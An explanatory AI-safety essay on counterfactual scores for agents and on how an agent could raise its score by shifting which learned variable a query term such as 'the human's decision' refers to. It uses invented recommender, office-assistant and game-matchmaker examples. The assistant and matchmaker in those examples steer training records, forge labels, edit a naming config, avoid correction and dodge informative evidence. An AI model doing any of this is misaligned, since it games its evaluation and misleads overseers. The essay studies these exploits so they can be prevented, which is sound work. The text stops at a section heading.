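# How an agent can gain by redrawing the variables its counterfactual queries are stated over

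## Counterfactual queries and the variables they name

A counterfactual query is a question about what would have happened if some variable had taken another value, such as whether a commuter would have got to work on time by another road, or what a person would have decided if an AI system had stayed silent. AI safety researchers have proposed scoring artificial agents on the answers to such queries, because an agent scored on what actually happens can gain by manipulating the people or measurements involved. Computing the answer requires a model and a way to determine which part of it represents "the person's decision". If the agent learns the model, its own behaviour can affect which part that is, so its score can rise even though nothing about the person has changed. The literature has no established name for this exploit, but it has most of the vocabulary needed to describe it.

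### World models and latents

A world model is a model of the environment that an agent learns and uses to predict the effects of its actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, but it adopts a standard mathematical framework, the partially observable Markov decision process. In this framework, the environment's state changes after each action with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent then receives an observation that reveals only part of the new state, so it keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it with each observation.

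A commuter's picture of the morning works in much the same way. She sees brake lights ahead and the clock on the dashboard, and she can infer that the whole city is congested today, though she can't see it. A variable that a world model infers rather than observes is called a latent. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* points out that most of what people think and care about is latent. People infer trees, cars and other people's happiness from light and sound, and the raw data may never determine the true values of these variables.

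### A causal model of a morning commute

To answer "what if" questions, a model has to represent which variables depend on which. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) describes a causal model as two sets of variables and a set of equations. The model does not explain the background variables. Every other variable has an equation that computes its value from the rest. The values of the background variables determine all the others, so all the uncertainty in the model is about the background variables.

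Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) has a small example, given here with different letters. A commuter chooses each morning between road 0 and road 1 by tossing a coin; call the choice R. On half of all days traffic is bad everywhere (B = 1). Independently of that, each road has an accident with probability 1/2 (A₀ = 1 or A₁ = 1). The commuter meets a jam, J = 1, if the day is bad or her own road has an accident:

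J = max(B, A₀) if R = 0, and J = max(B, A₁) if R = 1.

An intervention, written do(R = 0), replaces the equation for R with the constant 0 and leaves every other equation unchanged. This cuts R off from its usual causes, which is why intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Suppose the commuter chose her road after listening to the traffic report, and took road 1 mainly on bad days. Seeing her on road 1 would then be evidence of a bad day, but putting her there by intervention would not be, because the report would no longer affect which road she took.

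One morning she takes road 1 and hits a jam. Would road 0 have been clear? The tempting calculation applies do(R = 0) to the model as it stands. Road 0 is clear only if B = 0 and A₀ = 0, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. But this ignores what she has just learned. Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual query has three steps, and it begins with the evidence:

1. Abduction: infer the background conditions from what happened. If the day had been good and road 1 free of accidents, she would have met no jam. That leaves three combinations of B and A₁, all equally likely, and the day is bad in two of them. The probability of a bad day goes up from 1/2 to 2/3.
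2. Action: intervene, here with do(R = 0).
3. Prediction: recompute the outcome with the updated background. Road 0 is now clear with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The drop from 1/4 to 1/6 comes entirely from abduction. The jam made it more likely that the whole city was congested, in which case the other road would not have helped.

Learned world models do not carry out this step by default. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines models that generate video of a drive under a chosen trajectory, which their developers often describe as capable of counterfactual prediction. In one recorded drive, a red car comes out of a side street, and the query is what the camera would have filmed if the recording vehicle had accelerated. The usual method gives the model the new trajectory and the footage up to the moment of the change, but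 nothing filmed afterwards. The model therefore has no evidence that the red car was coming and can produce a plausible video without it, which is the same error as answering 1/4 instead of 1/6 in the commuter example.

To measure the error, Zhang and colleagues used a driving simulator, where they could rerun the same world under the other trajectory and record the true outcome. Both models they tried failed to match it with their standard predictions. When the researchers transferred the later footage to the new camera view and had the model fill in only the gaps, they recovered much of the missing content. Their test is an easy case because it covers short stretches in which the other road users do not react to the change.

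Even a model that performs all three steps correctly can give a wrong counterfactual answer while making no wrong predictions about interventions. Hardt and Recht note that two models can share a graph and behave identically under every intervention, yet disagree about a counterfactual. For example, two models might describe a lamp with a switch and a hidden coin toss. In the first, the toss decides whether the lamp is lit and the switch does nothing. In the second, the lamp follows the toss when the switch is off and does the opposite when the switch is on. Under either model, an experimenter who sets the switch either way finds the lamp lit half the time. But if the switch was off and the lamp was dark, the first model implies that the lamp would have stayed dark had the switch been on, while the second implies that it would have lit up. No number of experiments with the switch can decide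 between them. The counterfactual answer depends on how the model represents the hidden background, which a learned model does through its latents.

### Scoring an agent on what would have happened

The standard example of a counterfactual score involves a recommender system, a program that picks posts for a user to read. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) and *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) both analyse it. The designers want posts that suit the user, and they reward the system for clicks. But posts also change opinions, and a user with stronger emotions may be easier to predict and so click more.

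In a hypothetical example, a user with neutral opinions clicks on 4 out of 10 apolitical posts and 3 out of 10 political ones. Seeing political posts repeatedly polarises her, after which she clicks on 6 out of 10 of them. A recommender that earns a point per click does best by showing her political posts and collecting 6 points per 10 posts, although she initially preferred apolitical ones.

Both papers propose the same change. The recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's opinions as they were before the recommender acted. Political posts are now worth 3 points and apolitical posts 4, so the recommender shows apolitical posts. It can still polarise the user, but it gets no reward for doing so.

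Everitt and colleagues make this precise with the notion of an instrumental control incentive. An agent has such an incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. Formally, let S be the score, and let S with the subscript X_d be the score that would result if the agent's action stayed as it is while the variable X took the value it would have had under another action d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the agent has observed, if under every optimal policy

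E[S_{X_d}] ≠ E[S].

When the recommender is rewarded for clicks, its optimal action is to show political posts, which gives a score S of 6. If it showed the same posts but the user had the opinions she would have had after seeing apolitical posts, S would fall to 3. Because of this difference, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her opinions. The redesigned score is not computed from her influenced opinions, so replacing them would not change it.

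Anyone can check whether the incentive is possible, without using numbers, by drawing a causal influence diagram, a graph with one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its score and others for the remaining variables. Arrows between the nodes represent causal influence. Everitt and colleagues prove that, when the agent makes a single decision, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision to the score through X. "Admits" means that some set of equations fitting the graph would produce the incentive, so a path shows only that the incentive is possible, while the lack of a path rules it out for all such equations. In the original recommender, the path runs from posts to influenced opinions to clicks. In the redesigned one, influenced opinions have no arrow into the score.

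The arrow from posts to opinions remains, so the recommender may still change opinions as a side effect. Carey and colleagues add two practical conditions. The click predictor must not have learned the effects of opinion change from its training data, which might mean training it on users who each saw only one post. And the lack of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable is a proxy for it, since an incentive on the proxy could lead to the same behaviour.

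Question-answering systems have a similar problem. Suppose a trusted system is rewarded for accurate forecasts and predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If investors believe it, the company may collapse, and the system then receives full reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, discuss a remedy called the counterfactual oracle, which receives the reward its answer would have earned if nobody had read it. The actual share price then no longer affects the reward, so the system has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. They expect the same approach to work for incentive problems in many other settings. Path-specific objectives, which exclude gains made through a protected part of the environment, are one such extension.

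### From words to latents

Each of these designs contains a phrase, such as "the user's original opinions" or "the human's decision", that has to be connected to a variable. In the commute model the connection is trivial, because whoever wrote down R also defined it as the choice of road. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) states that causal models of this type "assume the causal variables (symbols) are given". Video, text and click logs do not come divided into variables. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), unless the data is already arranged in tables, a learner has to work out for itself what the variables are and how many there are.

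A learner's latents are initially just numbers in a network, with no labels such as "original opinions". A naming rule determines which latent a term in the query refers to. An engineer might decide to treat a certain block of numbers as the user's opinions, or a procedure might pick the latent that agrees best with a few hundred labelled examples. The rule may also be implicit, a by-product of how somebody connected the predictor to the rest of the system. A counterfactual score needs a naming rule because do(X = x) has no meaning until X is a particular variable.

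Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* is the published work closest to the naming rule. It asks which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to a given latent in somebody's model, and what "correspond" means. There may be no answer, since a person can care about the happiness of ghosts, which matches nothing in the world. Wentworth is more hopeful about trees, because the concept picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps with prediction, so an alien with a very different world model could find it too. "The human's decision" probably lies between these two cases. People do make decisions, but whether a decision is the thought, the spoken word or the press of a button is partly convention, and a world model can predict well under any of these readings.

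*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of how an agent that learns what humans want could robustly identify "humans" in the world. It treats this as separate from manipulation, since an agent might identify the humans correctly and still change their values into ones that are easier to satisfy. The recommender papers deal with manipulation. Their graphical test starts from a diagram whose nodes are already named, so it takes the naming rule as fixed. In the conclusion of *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the causal relationships must be known beforehand and that causal diagrams cannot easily express relationships that change over time.

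The variables named in an agent's counterfactual queries change if the agent keeps learning, because new data alter its latents. The agent's own actions help determine what data arrive. Suppose the redesigned recommender has one latent for this user's opinions before she joined and another for the typical opinions of users like her, who are polarised. The naming rule assigns "original opinions" to whichever latent better predicts her recent clicks. The recommender shows her a run of football posts, which don't change her politics but draw clicks that the group latent predicts better. After the next round of training, "original opinions" refers to the group's opinions. Political posts are now worth 6 points instead of 3, and the recommender's best available score rises from 4 to 6. If its training counts points earned after the retraining, it has a reason to choose the football posts. The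 diagram correctly shows no path through her original opinions, because no action can change the past. But it has no node for the naming rule, which is how the recommender gains.

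## Which latent counts as the human's decision

The recommender in the last example gained because "original opinions" came to refer to a different latent. A second, invented example has enough numbers to show exactly where such a gain comes from.

### The pre-ticked form

An assistant drafts spending plans for an office manager. Each plan comes with an approval form on which "approve" is already ticked, and the form is filed automatically that way at the end of the day unless she changes it. The assistant normally sends her a message about each plan, which prompts her to open the form. Her employer worries that the assistant will learn to write persuasive messages, so the employer uses a counterfactual score: for each of 100 plans, the assistant earns 10 points if the manager would have approved the plan without receiving a message.

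The assistant's world model contains two latents that could count as "the manager's decision". Latent J is her judgement of a plan after weighing it up. Latent C is the form as submitted. If the assistant stayed silent, she would think well of 10 of the 100 plans. But with no message to prompt her, she would open few of the forms and untick only 10 of the 90 plans she disliked. Silence would therefore leave 10 plans approved under J and 90 under C. The assistant scores 100 if "decision" means J and 900 if it means C.

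The employer has labelled records of 200 past cases. After each case, a clerk asked the manager whether she had decided for or against the plan and wrote down her answer. The naming rule gives the word "decision" to whichever latent matches more of the labels. J matches 196 and C matches 194, so J gets the name. The result is close because the assistant sent its usual message in all 200 cases, and the manager opened the forms and made them match her judgement. J and C therefore rarely differ in the records, but they would differ on 80 of every 100 plans if the assistant sent no message.

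The clerk keeps adding recent cases to the records, and the assistant can influence which ones by rearranging its work. It gives up 50 points to bring forward 20 routine stationery orders. The manager signs these without weighing them up, and when the clerk asks, she truthfully answers that she approved all 20. C matches all 20 new labels. J matches only 15, because she would have turned down five of the orders if she had thought about them. C now matches more labels overall, 214 to J's 211, so it counts as the human's decision. The same 100 plans now earn 900 points, or 850 after subtracting the 50 points the assistant gave up. The manager's opinion of the plans and the way the forms work haven't changed, and the clerk has recorded every answer faithfully.

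Persuading the manager would have gained the assistant nothing. Suppose it spends 50 points on persuasive messages and she approves 95 of the plans. The score is computed under do(messages = none), which removes the messages and all their effects on her. J still gives 10 approvals, so the assistant is left with 100 − 50 = 50 points. The same intervention does not protect against the steering, because the employer first picks the latent from the records in the actual world and only then works out what value that latent would have had without the messages.

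### Splitting the gain in two

Let V(a, b) be the score when the assistant takes action a and "decision" has the naming b. Here a is business as usual and b is J, while a′ is steering the records and b′ is C. The change in the score splits into two parts:

V(a′, b′) − V(a, b) = [V(a′, b) − V(a, b)] + [V(a′, b′) − V(a′, b)]

850 − 100 = (50 − 100) + (850 − 50) = −50 + 800.

The first bracket keeps the old naming and changes the action, so it includes everything the assistant gains or loses through its effects on the world, including by direct tampering. The second bracket keeps the action and changes only what the word refers to, so it measures the effect of redrawing. Steering loses 50 points in the first bracket and gains 800 in the second.

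Direct tampering can still raise the assistant's score if the silence in the query starts too late. Suppose the query removes only the messages sent in the week of the plans. The month before, the assistant cultivates the manager's taste for lavish spending, so that she would approve 40 of the plans even if it sent no messages that week. Doing this lowers its score by 50, so it scores 400 − 50 = 350, and the whole gain is in the first bracket.

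| Action | "Decision" refers to | Score | Change through the world | Redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | J | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade her during the week | J | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| Persuade her the month before | J | 350 | +250 | 0 |
| Steer the records | C | 850 | −50 | +800 |

The employer can deal with the early persuasion by starting the silence earlier, but that does nothing about the steering. More generally, nobody has a clean solution for agents that can influence the preferences they serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight notions of alignment for such agents and finds that each either leads to unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. All of this difficulty arises in the first bracket.

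The decomposition's second bracket matches the definition of an instrumental control incentive, though the decomposition itself does not come from a published source. If the causal influence diagram has a node N for the naming, a path leads from the steering through the records and N to the score. If the assistant steered the records but N kept the value it would have had without the steering, the score would fall from 850 to 50. The assistant therefore has an instrumental control incentive on N, the node that was missing from the recommender's diagram.

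The order of the two steps can matter. Suppose the assistant steers the records and also, before the silence begins, spends 20 points to make the form harder to change, so that all 100 forms would go through. It scores 1,000 − 70 = 930. If the old naming is kept for the first step, the change through the world is −70 and redrawing accounts for +900. If the naming changes first, redrawing accounts for +800 and the change through the world for +30. Interfering with the form is direct tampering with C, but it raises the score only because C has the name. The decomposition above counts this joint effect as redrawing, which is reasonable if the employer meant J all along.

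### Three routes to a new naming

The stationery orders changed the naming by selecting which true data arrived. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) contains the closest published case. A child is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor and decides by asking one parent. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child already knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career, although neither parent lies. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. In an unriggable process, the agent's final reward function, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

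The office fits this definition if we treat "10 points per plan approved by J" and "10 points per plan approved by C" as two reward functions and the naming rule as the process that learns which one applies. One of the paper's results then applies to the office, namely that a riggable agent may accept a loss that is certain under every reward function it could end up with. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever the career, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent in a small grid world where the mother was certain to answer "banker". The agent could have earned 9.9 points by walking straight to the money, but it went to the mother first and earned 9.5, because its reward function changed only when it heard her answer.

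Steering the records also loses the assistant 50 points compared with business as usual, whether "decision" means J or C, but the assistant still does it. Steering yields 50 points instead of 100 if "decision" means J, and 850 instead of 900 if it means C. An agent acting optimally under an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss on every fixed meaning, so this behavior is a useful warning sign that the process is riggable. The sign would not appear if steering carried no penalty.

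The blog post *Parable of the Dammed* tells a story with the same structure. Two feuding families agree on a river as the border between their lands. Each morning, a couple from one family drops a few stones into the water. The river shifts towards the neighbours, and the border moves with it, although the agreement hasn't changed. The same writer applies the idea to words in a comment on another post, *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*. People can shift a concept by creating new cases that partly match it but all differ from it in the same direction, much as planting new species would change what trees have in common. The stationery orders are such cases, because they are real decisions that consisted only of signing the form.

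Training pressure can also change a naming, without any action in the office. Suppose engineers train the network that computes "decision" to minimise the share of labels it gets wrong minus λ times the score, with the score written as a fraction of 1,000. This quantity is 0.02 − 0.1λ if the network computes J and 0.03 − 0.9λ if it computes C, so C gives the lower value when λ exceeds 1/80. A small weight on the score is therefore enough for training to favour C, and the assistant doesn't have to plan anything.

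*Embedded Agency* describes a related conflict between the part of an agent that forms beliefs and the part that uses those beliefs to judge how well the agent is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first. Demski and Garrabrant concede that treating the parts as agents with their own goals is not very realistic, but the calculation with λ does not need that assumption. Engineers can block this route by training the latents only on labels and predictions, not on the score, but the assistant could still steer the records.

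The crudest method is to edit the definition. If a line in a configuration file links "decision" to J, an assistant with write access can change it to C. This is an instance of what *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls reward function tampering. In the paper's example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the mistake, or step on floor tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. A standard agent gets the most reward by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything.

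Current agents can interfere with their own evaluations. *CheatBench* (2026) gives agents an assignment and a file that points to the reference answer, and counts reading or using the file as cheating. It also cites work in which agents trained in deliberately vulnerable environments attacked third-party systems to get higher rewards in simulated evaluations. Changing what a term refers to would require similar access, though neither result involves an agent doing so.

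*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend, into two types. Either the reward signal is flawed, or the environment has gaps that the agent can exploit. It adds that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward signal and the environment together specify the task. Steering the records could be either type, because the employer could fix it by changing the naming rule or by keeping the assistant away from the clerk's queue.

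### True records and false labels

The assistant could have moved the name more easily by forging labels. J leads by only two, so there are at least two records in which J matches the label and C does not. Reversing the labels on two such records would put C ahead by 196 to 194. The second bracket would again be +800, so forging labels is also redrawing. It leaves the manager's judgement and her forms unchanged and changes only which of them the name refers to.

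An auditor who checks individual records with the manager will discover the forgeries but will find nothing wrong with the stationery orders. To catch the steering, the auditor has to ask how those 20 cases got into the records.

Some cases fall in between. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that is rewarded for admitting entitled users to a private forum and checks whether they are entitled by asking for a password. The bot does best by telling everyone the password. The users then do know it, so the check gives a true result, but only because the bot has tampered directly with the variable that the check measures. The assistant could combine the two methods by wearing the manager out with long messages until she signs more forms without thinking, and then letting the clerk record what she decided, so that the labels would be true but the assistant would have changed her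 behaviour to get them.

Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering does not settle the case of the stationery orders. They count influence on a reward function as tampering if it breaks one of the conditions under which the user expected that function to match the intended one, but they exclude mere gaming. The steering is tampering if the employer assumed that the assistant would have no say in which cases the clerk saw, but may be only gaming if the employer never thought about it.

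The labels are also hard to call true because their truth can depend on the question they were supposed to settle. The manager said she had approved the five orders that she would have rejected on reflection. That is correct if deciding means signing, but not if it means weighing the order and reaching a conclusion. An employer who meant J could reasonably call those five labels mistakes. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post introducing the work by Armstrong and colleagues, makes the general point that observable facts do not by themselves establish what people prefer, so somebody has to supply a rule that connects the two.

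### How redrawing differs from honest learning

Forbidding any change in what "decision" refers to would block changes that a learning system sometimes needs. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines programmers who train a system to produce diamond. They label outcomes by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's world model. The system then learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms. The tool finds no carbon, so the system becomes indifferent between nearly all outcomes. It should instead work out that nuclei with six protons are the carbon atoms and attach the old labels to them. Soares uses the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding what the labels refer to in a changed model.

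Honest learning and redrawing can both move a word from one latent to another, so they must differ in the reason for the move. According to *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, a category is a probabilistic model, and redrawing its boundary changes the model's predictions. An agent may legitimately care about how well its model predicts the things that matter to it. If it prefers a model for some other feature, such as how flattering the model is, it will accept worse predictions to get that feature.

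The essay illustrates the disadvantage with a factory that sorts blue, egg-shaped objects containing vanadium from red cubes that contain none. Before anyone knows an object's category, guesses about its features have an average squared error of about 13.6. Knowing the natural category reduces this to 1.4, while knowing a category with an arbitrary, squiggly boundary reduces it only to 4.1.

That check would not catch the assistant, because C is a natural category. Submitted forms are real and predict what gets filed and what gets paid, and after the steering C fits the records even better than J. The exploit only requires an alternative category that is nearly as good and gives the assistant a higher reward.

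The agent's own expectations are more revealing. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that the employer meant C. If it inquires honestly, it should expect to conclude C 10% of the time, so the prospect of an answer leaves its expected score at 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 900 = 180. If it steers the records, it knows in advance that the answer will be C and that it will score 850. When a process settles what a word means, the agent should not be able to predict that one course of action will push the answer in a particular direction. *Learning and manipulating learning* calls this principle conservation of expected evidence, and it is the idea behind unriggability.

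Unriggability is not quite enough. In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can choose to have the reward reversed. Each reward function has a probability of 1/2 whether or not the agent does this, so the process is unriggable, yet the agent reverses its reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Their stronger condition, uninfluenceability, requires the reward function to depend only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot affect. For the office, the relevant fact would be what the employer meant by "decision" when it wrote the query, and the stationery orders would count only as evidence of that meaning.

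A naming that nobody can influence still does not prevent direct tampering. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of a reward permanently defined as the amount the human teacher smiles. The agent cannot change what it is rewarded for, so the process is unriggable, but it has a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that induce smiling. In the decomposition, the second bracket is zero, but the first can be just as large as before.

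### Rescoring and asking

One proposal is to calculate every score under both the old and new naming and, if the results differ, ask the designers which meaning they intended. In the office, the old naming gives 50 for steering and 100 for business as usual, so an assistant rewarded on the old naming has no reason to steer. This resembles evaluating plans with the agent's current reward function or current world model.

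Rescoring works only if the employer keeps the old naming fixed over the whole period the assistant plans for. Suppose the employer instead uses the naming from the start of each week, and the assistant cares about two weeks of scores. In the first week, the assistant steers the records and earns 50 under J. In the second week, the old naming is C, and the assistant earns 900 without further effort. Its total is 950, compared with 200 for two ordinary weeks. One version of the parable ends the same way, with the couple's descendants moving the river so slowly that nobody notices until the other family has died out.

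Keeping it fixed also has drawbacks. If the first 200 records had happened to favour C, rescoring would preserve the mistake. An agent that plans ahead may also try to avoid being corrected. In the example with rocks and diamonds, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function and anticipates that a correction would change its later behaviour. It stays away from the user and keeps gathering rocks. Another version, which plans as though its reward function will never change, doesn't avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds. Rescoring also requires that J still exist after the world model is retrained, or at least that the old latent can be reliably translated into the new model.

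An alternative design, which allows for correction, treats the labels as evidence of what the employer meant instead of counting matches. Under certain assumptions, such an agent's only incentive regarding the data is to make them more informative. The assistant would then give the stationery orders little weight, because it would know that it had picked them and that the manager had not thought about them. But somebody has to specify how likely each label is under each possible meaning. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the system can't learn this from experience, since it never observes the intended reward. They also warn that an incentive to gather information could lead an agent to interrogate people forcefully.

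Asking the designers would be more direct. Soares argues that a safe learner must recognise when its training data leave a question open and put that question to its operators. His example is an old story about a program that seemed to have learned to spot tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the program had learned to detect brightness. In the version in Arbital's *Inductive ambiguity*, a person in the program's position could ask which category was meant, or produce new pictures to distinguish between the possible categories. Taylor et al. (2016) include detecting this kind of ambiguity among eight research topics for machine learning systems that must not make serious mistakes.

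*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents a method that learns several interpretations that fit the same labels, then uses a few extra labels to choose between them. With ambiguous training data, it performs much better than earlier approaches. It needs unlabelled examples from the setting where the system will be used, which for the office means silent days. The employer could switch the assistant off for a day, pick a plan that the manager disliked but whose form went through ticked, and state whether that counts as a decision to approve. That one answer would settle the choice between interpretations, which the 220 labels separated by a margin of three.

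More labels of the usual kind would not be a substitute. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* describes two settings with the same labelled cases but different correct answers for an unlabelled case. A system with only those labels must decline to answer that case or risk being wrong in one of the settings.

The right question is harder to find when there are more than two candidates. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about differences in elevation, and asks whether happy people need brains only after its programmers have lost interest. The assistant may also do better by not asking. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' grid worlds, both parents would answer "doctor", but until the agent asks, its reward is the average of the rewards for the two careers. It avoids the parents and goes to the money,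 which gives it 4.9 points by its own measure and −0.1 by the correct one. If the office averaged the two namings until the question was answered, the assistant would earn 500, and an answer of "J" would cut that to 100. The employer therefore has to ask the questions and choose the test cases itself.

The assistant also has to receive the answer in a form that does not raise the same problem again. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if a system learns by "asking a parent", somebody must define "asking" and "parent". If the employer answers through a dialog box with "C" already selected, and the assistant's world model has one latent for the box and another for what the employer thinks, "the employer's answer" is as ambiguous as "the manager's decision". The designers can avoid this by writing their choice directly into the naming rule, but only if they can tell which numbers in the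 network represent the manager's judgement and which represent the form.

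## Item rankings and game knowledge in a player model

In the office example, one day without messages would have shown the difference between the manager's judgement and her forms. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) describe an agent that can't separate its two latents this way, because they change together whatever it does. They criticise the repair for the click-driven recommender, which computes the score from the user's original opinions instead of her influenced ones. They apply the repair to a mobile game, where it works for one weapon and can fail for another.

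### A matchmaker that sells weapons

An agent picks the opponent for each new player's first match, and its score is the money she then spends on weapons. The agent can raise its score by matching her with a stronger player who carries an expensive weapon, a method for which Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent. She loses, decides that the weapon was why she lost, and buys it. Let R be her ranking of the weapons after the match and R₀ her ranking before it. To remove the agent's incentive to distort R, the designers change the score to what she would have spent if she had still held R₀, everything else being equal.

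Armstrong and Gorman compare the last four words to a partial derivative, which has no meaning until somebody says which other variables stay constant. For example, when you start widening a square with sides of 3 metres, its area grows by 3 square metres per metre if the height stays the same, but at first it doesn't grow if the perimeter stays the same. In the game, the match also changes the player's knowledge of fighting, K. The post assumes that only R and K affect her purchases, and the repaired score keeps K at its value after the match.

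In the version where the repair works, the game sells a wooden spoon, a longsword and a Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword of Doom. The player knows at the start that the spoon is inferior and the two swords are equally good. The flaming sword has sparkles and sound effects and costs more. The post gives no prices, so suppose the longsword costs $5 and the flaming sword $20. If she faces a strong opponent with a longsword, she learns that swords are useful but doesn't change her ranking, so she buys the longsword. If an equally strong opponent has the flaming sword, she learns the same thing but also comes to overrate that sword, and she buys it for $20. A matchmaker scored on actual sales therefore chooses the opponent with the flaming sword.

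Under the repaired score, both opponents are worth $5. A player who knows that swords are useful and ranks the two equally will buy the cheaper one. The matchmaker has plenty of data on such players, because every match against a longsword produces one. It gains nothing by choosing the flaming sword, but it can still do so. Armstrong and Gorman acknowledge that such repairs often still allow bad policies and remove only part of the incentive for them.

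### When skill changes along with the ranking

The other version replaces the flaming sword with a Flaming Poisoning Raging Mace of Doom, which we can suppose also costs $20. The mace is exactly as good as the longsword but handles differently, and a player who loses to a mace starts learning to use one. After a longsword match, she has some skill with swords and her item ranking is unchanged, whereas after a mace match she has some skill with maces and overrates them.

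The repaired score requires a combination that no match produces, namely skill with maces and the original ranking. Armstrong and Gorman define the score through a conditional probability:

P(score = x | mace opponent, R₀ = r₀) := P(spending = x | mace opponent, R = r₀).

The right-hand side describes the spending of players who faced a mace and kept their ranking. If there are no such players, it conditions on an event that never happens, so the data cannot supply a value.

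The matchmaker's world model has to supply one anyway. In one model that fits all the data, the ranking model, players pay $20 because their ranking has changed, while in another, the knowledge model, they pay it because they have learned to use a mace.

| Case | Skill | Ranking | Ranking model | Knowledge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword match | Sword | Original | $5 | $5 |
| Mace match, as it happens | Mace | Inflated | $20 | $20 |
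| Mace match, as the repaired score counts it | Mace | Original | $5 | $20 |

The repair works with the ranking model, but with the knowledge model it leaves the score unchanged, and the matchmaker still steers its players toward maces.

There are also models in between. Let k = 1 if the player has mace skills and r = 1 if her ranking is inflated, and suppose the model predicts that she will spend

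5 + 15[wk + (1 − w)r]

dollars, for some weight w between 0 and 1. In every match k equals r, so every value of w fits the data equally well. The repaired score of a mace match is 5 + 15w, which exceeds the longsword's $5 unless w is exactly 0. A common way of breaking such ties in regression is to prefer small coefficients. Here that gives w = 1/2, and the mace match is worth $12.50.

Armstrong and Gorman trace the trouble to mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

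I(K; R) = Σ p(k, r) log₂[p(k, r) / (p(k) p(r))].

If half the players face each opponent, the mutual information is 0 bits in the sword version, because K is the same for everyone. In the mace version it is 1 bit, because each variable determines the other.

In real data, a few players would keep their ranking after a mace match. The post's example is an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. Suppose that 10 players out of 10,000 keep their ranking, and that 8 of them are artists who buy the mace while 2 buy the longsword. Their average spending is $17, so the repaired score of a mace match is $17, and 10 unusual people determine how the matchmaker treats the other 9,990. If the 10 had instead put down their phones and bought nothing, the score would have been zero. The definition selects players who happened to keep their ranking, rather than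 intervening to restore an ordinary player's ranking. Armstrong and Gorman conclude that the agent's behaviour becomes hard to predict and could be sensible or crazy.

### Which model training tends to favour

Armstrong and Gorman also argue that learning tends to favour the actions that scored best before the repair. Suppose the matchmaker initially has no data on R. Mace matches raise spending by changing R, but the matchmaker learns only that mace matches and mace skills correlate with high spending. If it then receives the data on R, and the score sets R to r₀, the correlation disappears entirely in some set-ups, but there is no general reason why it should. Usually it only weakens, and manipulative actions still predict a higher repaired score. The argument is informal, with no theorem or experiment to support it, but the regression above behaves this way.

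The argument concerns correlations in the data, so it would apply even to a predictor that gained nothing from its own answers. Rewarding a high counterfactual score in training would further favour the knowledge model, though this is an inference and not a claim in the post. If training minimises prediction errors minus λ times the score, as in the office example, it favours the knowledge model for any λ above zero, because the two models make the same errors.

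The split used for the office also applies here. Going from a longsword match under the ranking model to a mace match under the knowledge model changes the score by

20 − 5 = (5 − 5) + (20 − 5) = 0 + 15.

The agent's entire gain comes from redrawing the variables. In the knowledge model, "item rankings" refers to something that doesn't affect what the player buys, and the part of her that makes her overpay counts as game knowledge.

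An agent that plans ahead could also avoid evidence that would settle which player model is right. Suppose the designers let the matchmaker offer a tutorial that teaches the mace without the humiliating defeat. If players who took it went on to buy longswords, the data would rule out the knowledge model. The matchmaker would then get $5 per mace match instead of the current $20, so it has a reason not to offer the tutorial. Armstrong and colleagues' grid-world agent avoided its parents for the same reason.

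The knowledge model might also be true. Someone who has learned to swing a mace has a good reason to prefer one, even if she still thinks the two weapons are equally strong. In that case, $20 is the correct answer to the query, and perhaps the designers should have protected her knowledge too, not only her ranking.

### Replies from Everitt and Holtman

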